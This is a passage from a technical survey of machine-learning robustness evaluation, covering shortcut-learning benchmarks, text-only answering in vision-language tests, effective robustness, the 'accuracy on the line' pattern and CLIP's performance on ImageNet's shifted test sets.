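It is also unclear how much of CounterAnimal's drop the background causes. The tested CLIP model recognised 87.8% of vultures photographed in the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. But vultures in the sky are usually flying with their wings spread, while those in trees are usually perched, so the pose may matter as much as the background. ObjectNet assigned rooms and rotations at random to prevent such overlaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined which parts of the image CLIP relied on and attributed the errors to viewpoint,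 scale and confusion between similar species rather than mainly to backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) masked out the background before classification. For two of the strongest models, this left the gap between easy and hard photographs nearly unchanged, at around 10 points for one and 6 for the other.

### Do these benchmarks agree?

Researchers use shortcut benchmarks mainly to compare training methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious correlations, the links that shortcuts exploit. Some of these methods give more weight to images from small groups. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods to check whether the same methods do best on different benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, were only mildly correlated.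 Results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of objects in varied contexts, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++.

Even on one benchmark, the top-ranked method can differ between evaluations. On Waterbirds, a method called DFR ranks first in the published results, but in Bell and colleagues' own evaluation, LISA was best at 86.98%, with simple reweighting 0.3 points behind.

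Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training must produce clearly different accuracies in different groups. Otherwise there is no failure to repair.
- Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

To say which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. They train a network in the ordinary way (*M*ₒ) and again with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size (*M*ᵣ), which removes most of the reward for using the shortcut. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels *Y* of the images *X* in the worst group:

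$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_r)}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_o)}$$

*K* is high when penalising the shortcut greatly improves performance on the worst group, and near zero when it makes no difference. The table's two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column is higher when a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls faster as the difference in *K* grows.

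| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
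| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the conditions, and that Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI, a text benchmark, fail the last one. ImageNetBG is the version of ImageNet-9 labelled "Original", so this result has little bearing on the comparison between same-class and random backgrounds. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check. Its groups are two continents, which a network can hardly tell apart from the pictures, so there is no usable shortcut, yet it passes the first two conditions. A gap between groups is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on the cue that defines them.

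The conditions have no fixed thresholds. MetaShift passes the second condition with a spread of 2.95 points, and ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16. The high agreement scores of Waterbirds and Citybirds also may not be fully independent, because Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by copying Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

One test of the conditions for a valid benchmark is whether they help someone choose a method for a new dataset. Picking the method with the best average over valid benchmarks, instead of over all benchmarks, gave higher worst-group accuracy on six of nine datasets. If the two approaches were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Using the benchmark most like one's own problem is sensible, but there is still little evidence for this way of measuring similarity.

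### When the shortcut still works on the test images

Waterbirds includes exceptions by design. Many other benchmarks, called domain generalization benchmarks, take their training and test images from different sources, such as different hospitals or wildlife cameras, in the hope that shortcuts learned from one will fail on the other. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in most of these benchmarks the shortcuts don't fail badly enough to matter.

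An earlier abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, puts the condition in words: the link between shortcut and label must reverse on the test images, or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. A small model shows how weak. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. A classifier adds up an intended feature with mean *y*·*m* and a shortcut with mean *y*·*s*, each with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and gives the shortcut a weight *w*. If Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, its accuracy is

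$$A(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m + w s}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right)$$

A classifier that ignores the shortcut has accuracy Φ(*m*). For positive *w*, using the shortcut lowers accuracy only if

$$s < m\,\frac{\sqrt{1+w^2}-1}{w}$$

Suppose both features have strength 1 in training, where the best weight is 1. The threshold is then 0.41.

| Strength of the shortcut on the test images | Accuracy using the shortcut (%) | Accuracy ignoring it (%) |
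|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 | 84.1 |
| 0 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0 | 84.1 |

At a strength of 0.6, the test ranks the classifier that uses the shortcut above the one that ignores it, even though the first loses five points between training and test images. That loss therefore does not show that the test penalises shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark with this kind of ranking misspecified.

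ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label, can show whether a model relies on colour because one of its test sets reverses the usual link between colour and label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), standard methods kept high accuracy where the colours followed the usual pattern and did poorly where they were reversed. Adding another training set with the usual pattern did not help, but adding one with mostly reversed colours brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median.

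Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues draw their main evidence about real images from accuracy on the line, the tendency of models with higher in-distribution accuracy to be more accurate on shifted images too. They prove that this pattern disappears when a shift exposes harmful shortcuts, yet most of the leading datasets they audited still show it. *Spawrious* (2023) had similarly criticized individual datasets. In a benchmark of satellite images, for example, the mix of labels differs between African and other regions, but the test images come from different years than the training images and don't reverse the link between region and label.

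Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses collapsed lungs to illustrate the danger. X-rays of patients with the condition often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not been treated yet. If patients at a second hospital also have chest tubes, testing there will not reveal the problem.

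Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shortcuts inside the same benchmarks. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, then used a program to search the shifted test images for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They ran the search with one group of models and checked the result with another.

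| Dataset | Shifted test images | Largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| VLCS (objects from four datasets) | 2,656 | 800 |
| PACS (objects in several art styles) | 3,929 | 250 |

The correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.89 on all of Terra Incognita's test images, but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 of them. That subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rest looked more like the training images, with centred bobcats in daylight. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets.

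A search like this reports the most unfavourable images it can find, but luck doesn't explain the negative correlation, because it also held for models that weren't used in the search. Wrong labels might explain it. If a lynx is labelled "bobcat", better models will call it a lynx more often and lose accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that the correlation on the most frequently misclassified images is near zero, so their program does not simply pick difficult or mislabelled pictures. But a hospital that records some diagnoses differently from other hospitals could still produce the negative correlation. A stronger test would be to describe the subset in words, such as "infrared pictures", collect new photographs that fit the description, and check whether the negative correlation returns.

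Teaching models the causes of a label, rather than whatever predicts it, is supposed to help them generalize to new domains. Results on domain-generalization benchmarks have cast doubt on that promise, and *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) revisits the dispute. If a benchmark rewards shortcuts, it cannot reveal the advantage of a method that avoids them.

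A benchmark on which the shortcut still helps cannot test what the model relies on, but it is still useful if a deployed system will meet the same shift, because it measures the accuracy that matters there. The absence of accuracy on the line does not prove that a benchmark exposes a shortcut, since inconsistent labels could also remove the pattern.

### Questions answered without the picture

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It can use the question as a shortcut and ignore the picture. For example, a model that always answers "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" will usually be right. Researchers measure this reliance on the question by running the test again without the pictures.

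*MMGist* (2026) tested models without the images, allowing eight attempts per question. Models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, which is meant to require expert knowledge. Some questions give the answer away through their wording or implausible alternatives. Others can be answered with facts the model learned from text.

How large a problem this is depends on the arithmetic. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides accuracy without pictures by accuracy with them and finds that frontier models keep 70–80% on average. But part of that ratio is guessing. On a test with four options, a model that scores 50% with the pictures and guesses without them already has a ratio of 50%. Subtracting the chance level *c* gives the share of real performance that survives:

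$$\frac{A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}} \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{A_{\text{without}} - c}{A_{\text{with}} - c}$$

*Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models on text, pictures and sound together, measures scores relative to chance. Its models scored 9 to 23 points above chance with text alone, averaging 16, and about 45 to 55 points above chance with all three inputs. Text alone therefore accounts for about a third of their performance above chance. Without subtracting chance, the ratio would be about 55%. The benchmarks also differ, but some of the disagreement over how much models depend on text comes from the choice of formula.

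A high score without pictures shows a fault in the test, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the pictures when it has them. Someone who knows that bananas are yellow can still look at one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so comparing answers with and without the image gives only indirect evidence.

Testing a language model without training it on similar questions can also miss shortcuts in the answer key. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". A language model will learn this pattern if it is trained on similar questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore recommends that, before releasing the test, designers train a text-only model on part of it and measure how well the model answers the rest. This procedure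 gives every question a bias score. Designers can then rewrite high-scoring questions, vary the answers, or accept the bias.

The shortcut may also be in the image, so that a model can ignore the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions to measure whether models abstain when they can't tell. It checked how well simple classifiers could identify the unanswerable questions from the text alone or the image alone. The scores are the chance that the classifier ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 50% is guessing.

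| Test | From the question alone (%) | From the image alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, missing answers (MMAAD) | 100.0 | – |
| MM-UPD, mismatched pictures (MMIVQD) | – | 84.0 |
| TUBench, general pictures (UVQA) | 84.9 | – |
| TUBench, tables (UTabMWP) | – | 100.0 |
| VAD-R (new) | 48.1 | 47.2 |

The unanswerable questions in the first row were made by deleting the correct option, which left a perfect clue. In TUBench's tables, the clue was the mark left by covering part of the picture. Neither classifier found a usable clue in the new test, VAD-R, but with 300 questions a small shortcut could go undetected.

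### Paired pictures and counterfactual ones

The best-known fix dates from 2017, when Goyal and colleagues added images to a popular visual question dataset so that each question had two similar images with different answers. A model that cannot see the images gives the same answer for both, so it gets at most one right and scores zero if credit requires both. Scoring by pairs also lowers the reward for guessing, because a model that picks at random between the two correct answers gets both right only a quarter of the time.

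In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues instead made the balance of answers differ between training and test. If most bananas are yellow in training but green in the test, a model that has learned to answer "yellow" by default loses accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues require this reversal.

Newer tests are meant to use questions that can't be answered without the image. On the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models scored 34 to 61 points lower without the images, and no type of question remained largely answerable from text. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that models without the images correctly answered 11.5–33% of questions in two older medical image datasets, but only 2–10% of the open-ended questions in a new set of CT and MRI scans. Some of that improvement could come from harder questions with more possible answers, which make a blind guess less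 likely to be right even if the wording is no better. The comparison means little unless accuracy with the images is well above accuracy without them.

These repairs remove the advantage of guessing, but when a picture matches what a model expects, a correct answer still doesn't show whether the model used the picture or its prior knowledge. Counterfactual pictures separate the two by showing something that contradicts that knowledge. For example, a test can show a model a realistic picture of a zebra with five legs and ask how many legs are visible. An answer of "five" must come from the picture, while "four" suggests that the model relied on its knowledge of zebras instead. "Seven" suggests that the model miscounted, which is a different fault.

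A model that counts four legs on a zebra edited to have five may be relying on prior knowledge, but it could also be bad at counting, or the editing program could have drawn the fifth leg badly. Designers can check the drawing by showing the picture to people, and check the model's counting by asking it to count five similar shapes that belong to no familiar animal. If people see five legs and the model counts the shapes correctly but still gives the zebra four legs, prior knowledge is the likely reason. The question also has to ask about the zebra in the picture, because "four" is a correct answer to "How many legs does a zebra have?"

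## How should robustness be scored when models differ in overall accuracy?

A model that does well on ordinary photographs usually does well on unusual ones too, so its accuracy on a shifted test set partly reflects general skill. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two invented models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with only five for the first.

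The size of the drop can mislead too, because ordinary models lose different amounts at different levels of accuracy. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the much more accurate PNASNet lost 10.7, though nobody had designed either to be robust. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what is normal for its accuracy. Let β(*x*) be the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy on the shifted images:

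$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Recht and colleagues fitted the line 1.11*x* − 20.2 to ImageNetV2, and this line can serve as β. The example below applies it to two invented models, C and D.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 60 | 85 |
| Accuracy on ImageNetV2 (%) | 48 | 74 |
| Drop (points) | 12 | 11 |
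| Ratio of the two accuracies | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy expected from the line (%) | 46.4 | 74.15 |
| Effective robustness (points) | +1.6 | −0.15 |

D has the smaller drop and keeps a larger share of its accuracy, but any ordinary model that scores 85% on ImageNet would do the same. C does better on ImageNetV2 than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest. D is still the better choice for classifying photographs like ImageNetV2's, because its accuracy on them is 26 points higher.

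A training method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse. Suppose researchers produced C by retraining a model that had scored 70% and 57.5%, which is exactly on the line. Effective robustness rose from 0 to 1.6 points, but accuracy fell on both test sets. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares the retrained model *f*′ with the original *f* on the shifted images:

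$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

For C it is −9.5 points. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

Some researchers instead use the ratio of a model's accuracy under a shift to its ImageNet accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) calls a model robust if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under a shift. The three models that met both criteria on natural shifts were all trained on web data. But a fixed cutoff for the ratio is easier for more accurate models to reach. On the ImageNetV2 line, an ordinary model keeps 77% of its accuracy if it scores 60% on ImageNet, and 87% if it scores 85%.

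Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, calls the ratio "effective robustness" but warns that Taori and colleagues define the term differently. The study trained small networks to copy another network's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image influences the processing of the others. Across 15 runs, the ratio rose with the length of training (a correlation of 0.978), while effective robustness by Taori and colleagues' definition tended to fall as training got longer. Readers therefore need to check which formula a paper uses before comparing results.

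### Image difficulty and model skill

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why dozens of different networks might fall on one line. Each image has a difficulty *t*, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Equivalently, the classifier succeeds whenever *t* + *e* is less than *s*, where *e* is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution.

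If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then *t* + *e* is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The classifier's accuracy on the test set is

$$A = P(t+e<s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

The probit of an accuracy, Φ⁻¹(*A*), undoes Φ and leaves the fraction in the brackets. Writing this out for a standard test set (1) and a shifted one (2), solving the first equation for *s* and substituting it into the second gives

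$$\Phi^{-1}(A_2) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

The line does not depend on the skill *s*, so all classifiers lie on it. Harder images lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty makes it flatter. Recht and colleagues stress that this explanation may not be the true one, and that other assumptions about difficulty would also produce a line.

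The derivation requires the same images to be difficult for every classifier. A network that recognises upside-down chairs as accurately as upright ones would break that assumption, and it would lie above the line on a test set full of upside-down chairs. Effective robustness is meant to detect such exceptions.

Under this model, drops and ratios are also poor measures of robustness. Suppose the two test sets have the same spread of difficulty and the shift lowers every probit by 0.3. A classifier with 50% standard accuracy falls 11.8 points to 38.2%, one with 90% falls 6.3 points to 83.7%, and one with 98% falls 2.0 points to 96.0%, although the three differ only in skill.

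### Fitting the baseline

A straight line in percentages cannot be right everywhere. The ImageNetV2 line gives a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 18.2% on ImageNet, and only 90.8% for a perfect one. Researchers therefore usually fit the line after transforming both accuracies with the probit or the very similar logit, ln(*x*/(1−*x*)), and then convert the result back into an accuracy. On the logit scale, the baseline is

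$$\beta(x) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where *w* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the fitted line.

The choice of scale matters most for weak models. The predictions in the last column below come from a probit line drawn through AlexNet and PNASNet for illustration, so they are exact for those two models. Fisher vectors are an image-classification method that predates the success of neural networks.

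| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Percentage line (%) | Probit line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 25.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 62.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 72.2 |

With a line fitted to percentage accuracies, the oldest method has an effective robustness of +5.3 points, far more than any of the networks. With a line fitted on the probit scale, it falls slightly below the line. The change also reduces model C's advantage from 1.6 points to 0.7 and lowers D's score from −0.15 to −0.9. Sampling error alone gives C's 0.7-point score a 95% interval of about ±1.1 points, so there is no good evidence that C is more robust than an ordinary model.

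Measuring the slope in percentages also weakens Recht and colleagues' argument that a slope above 1 is evidence against overfitting. A uniform increase in difficulty that lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to 44.0% would lower PNASNet's from 82.9% to 73.7%, a slope of 1.13. Harder images alone should therefore produce a slope slightly above 1, so mild overfitting could have reduced the slope without bringing it below 1.

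### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues used effective robustness to check whether methods claimed to make models robust work on real photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. For the baseline, they used only the 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet with no attempt to make them robust. Another 86 models used a robustness method, such as special data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and 30 were trained on much more data.

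On natural shifts between datasets, models' standard accuracy predicted their shifted accuracy well. A line relating the two accounted for 95% of the variation in shifted accuracy on ObjectNet and nearly all of it on ImageNetV2. Most robustness methods left models close to this line, so any improvement in their shifted accuracy was about what their standard accuracy would predict. A single line does not fit the results on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, because the trend bends sharply at that network's standard accuracy.

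Taori and colleagues also checked whether robustness to altered images predicts robustness to new photographs. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes meant to fool the model, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changed brightness, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions. But models trained on blurred or brightened images did not have substantial effective robustness to the dataset shifts.

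Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, shows why relative robustness is needed. Taori and colleagues tested models on the worst frame from a short stretch of video, with accuracy on the central frame as the baseline. On one video dataset, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, so on average they were less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

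The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, though the gains were small.

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same JFT collection | −0.23 |

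For EfficientNet-L2, the gain meant a drop of 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. The last two rows show that the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, or on 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the line. This suggests that more data of the same kind improves overall accuracy, but that a model needs different data to leave the line. However, the experiment covers only datasets smaller than ImageNet, and the models in the table differ in design and training method as well as data.

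Robustness methods have done better on images that look very different from photographs. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, two augmentation methods used together gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7, with a relative robustness of 5.7. Augmentation and adversarial training may discourage models from relying on texture, which drawings lack, but these results are weak evidence of how models will perform on new photographs.

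### Where the line holds

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern beyond ImageNet, using more than 3,000 trained models. These ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding the most similar training images, to modern networks. R² in the table is the share of variation in probit-scaled shifted accuracy that the line explains.

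| Standard test | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later replica, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Pose of rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
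| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, varying a network's size, stopping its training early or using as little as 1% of the training images changed its accuracy but kept it on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. On the wildlife photographs, however, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on the photographs, so a model's effective robustness there depends on which group supplies the baseline.

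No line fit the results on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals on which models have to detect tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95% on a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. If researchers fitted a line anyway, a model could have a large positive or negative effective robustness just because of the random numbers used to start its training.

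Miller and colleagues propose a theory of when a line should appear. It concerns two classes whose images have features scattered around opposite means, μ and −μ, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier weights the features by a vector θ of length 1. Suppose a shift changes the mean to *a*μ + *b*Δ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the noise by *g*. The two accuracies are then related by

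$$\Phi^{-1}(A_2) = \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_1) + \frac{b}{g\sigma}\,(\theta\cdot\Delta)$$

In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so θ·Δ is close to zero and only a line with slope *a*/*g* remains.

Models' accuracies on the original and shifted test sets should fall on a line if two conditions hold. The direction of the shift must be unrelated to the classifier, and the noise must grow without changing shape. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. With ordinary Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in all directions, unlike the natural variation among the images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44. With noise that matched the images' pattern of variation, R² rose to 0.93. The first condition fails when a shift reverses a shortcut that models have learned, such as relying on the backgrounds in Waterbirds,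 because the shift then changes a feature the classifiers use.

### Which test counts as standard?

Measuring effective robustness requires a standard test set. The choice is obvious for ImageNet-trained models, but much less so when they are compared with web-trained models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this choice can reverse which models appear more robust. The paper compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, the Flickr collection, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test.

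When Shi and colleagues used ImageNet as the standard test, models trained on YFCC were generally above the trend line for models trained on ImageNet, and so seemed more robust. The ImageNet models seemed more robust when the standard test was held-out YFCC images instead. A model usually does worse on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, so the trend line predicts a lower accuracy on the shifted test, which the model can easily exceed.

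Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once. With accuracies *x* and *y* on the two tests, the baseline becomes a plane:

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

The YFCC models' average effective robustness across four shifted test sets fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on 15 million images from LAION, another web collection, it fell from 5.96 to −0.00.

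Part of that reduction comes from the method. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same models they scored. Accuracy on LAION pictures partly indicates whether a model was trained on LAION, so including it in the fit can absorb almost any average difference between the groups. A better test is to score models left out of the fit. For CLIP models that others had trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points with the line to 1.3 with the plane, so the plane does predict new models much better. These models still had an advantage of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

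Whether to adjust for the second test at all is also debatable. If varied training data improves accuracy on both LAION's pictures and the shifted images, the adjustment removes the benefit that a buyer of the model cares about. The plane is suited to the narrower question of whether CLIP's training method adds anything beyond its data. Even then, researchers must know what each model was trained on, which they can't when a company keeps its training data private. Shi and colleagues add that if a model was trained on a large part of the web, its training data may already include images like those in the shifted test sets.

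### When more accurate models do worse

On some distribution shifts, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower accuracy on the shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten copies of a network that differed only in their random starting point, and retrained the last layer of each copy many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the versions that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one.

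The differences in standard accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained last layers with a penalty that pushed them toward different features. These layers covered a wider range of standard accuracies. As standard accuracy increased, accuracy on data from the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this falling trend. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions retrained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar standard accuracy and very different shifted accuracy, much like an earlier result from Wenzel and colleagues. Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations to varying extents on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. On such data, the common practice of choosing the model with the best standard accuracy can discard the one that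 works best under the shift.

Wrong labels in the training data can contribute to a negative correlation between standard and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the label, and gave images wrong labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, higher standard accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, even though the region was still a clue, and positive but weaker when networks had not fully memorised the wrong labels.

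To memorise a mislabelled image, a network has to use irrelevant details, because the features that indicate the image's true class don't match its label. Those details may change under a shift. More data does not necessarily help, because it brings more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy datasets raised standard accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy. Their satellite experiment used far more label noise than a carefully checked dataset would contain, so it shows that noise can reverse the trend but not that this is common.

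### Using the score

Effective robustness works best for testing whether a training method does more than raise general accuracy. Researchers can train the same networks on the same data with and without the method, plot both accuracies for each network, and see whether the method moves networks off the line. Before fitting a line, they should look at the plot, including networks saved at different stages of training, because there is no sensible baseline if the points form a band or a falling trend. Results for models more accurate than any in the baseline need extra caution, since their expected scores come from extending the line beyond the data.

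A high R² does not guarantee that the baseline is accurate enough to detect a small gain. A line fitted to models ranging from very poor to excellent has a high R² even if it misses many of them by a few points. In one of Shi and colleagues' fits, R² was 0.981 but the average error was 2.2 points, as large as the biggest gain from extra data in the table above. Anyone reporting effective robustness should therefore give the typical error of the fit, along with both accuracies, the models in the baseline and the scale used. Readers can then recalculate the score when better baseline models appear.

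When choosing a model for a known kind of shifted image, accuracy on those images matters more than effective robustness. A hospital buying a tumour detector needs the one that makes the fewest serious errors on its own slides, whether that comes from effective robustness or from higher overall accuracy.

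## What is still unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

By 2020, years of work on robustness methods had barely moved ImageNet-trained models off the line that relates accuracy on the standard test set to accuracy on shifted ones. CLIP, released a year later, was well above that line without any training on ImageNet's labels. Its broad training data may have taught it to recognise objects under new conditions. However, researchers had built the shifted test sets to differ from ImageNet rather than from the web. The conditions may not have been new to CLIP, because its 400 million web images already included many sketches, casual snapshots and unusual angles.

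### CLIP on ImageNet's shifted test sets

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, tests models on seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes) and two sets of video frames. On average, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6.

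OpenAI's researchers then kept CLIP's network fixed and fitted a classifier to its outputs, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet, and also rose clearly on ImageNetV2. But it fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The changes on the video frames were insignificant. Training the classifier on ImageNet therefore helped almost only on images collected by ImageNet's procedure.

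This step removed nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness, which is its accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. CLIP's accuracy on those images fell only slightly, but its ImageNet accuracy rose, which raised the predicted accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lose some of their robustness but keep a significant advantage over models trained only on ImageNet.

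Although a zero-shot model can't learn shortcuts from labelled training images it never uses, OpenAI's researchers acknowledge in a footnote that it can still learn shortcuts that its web data shares with the tests.

### Captions or images?

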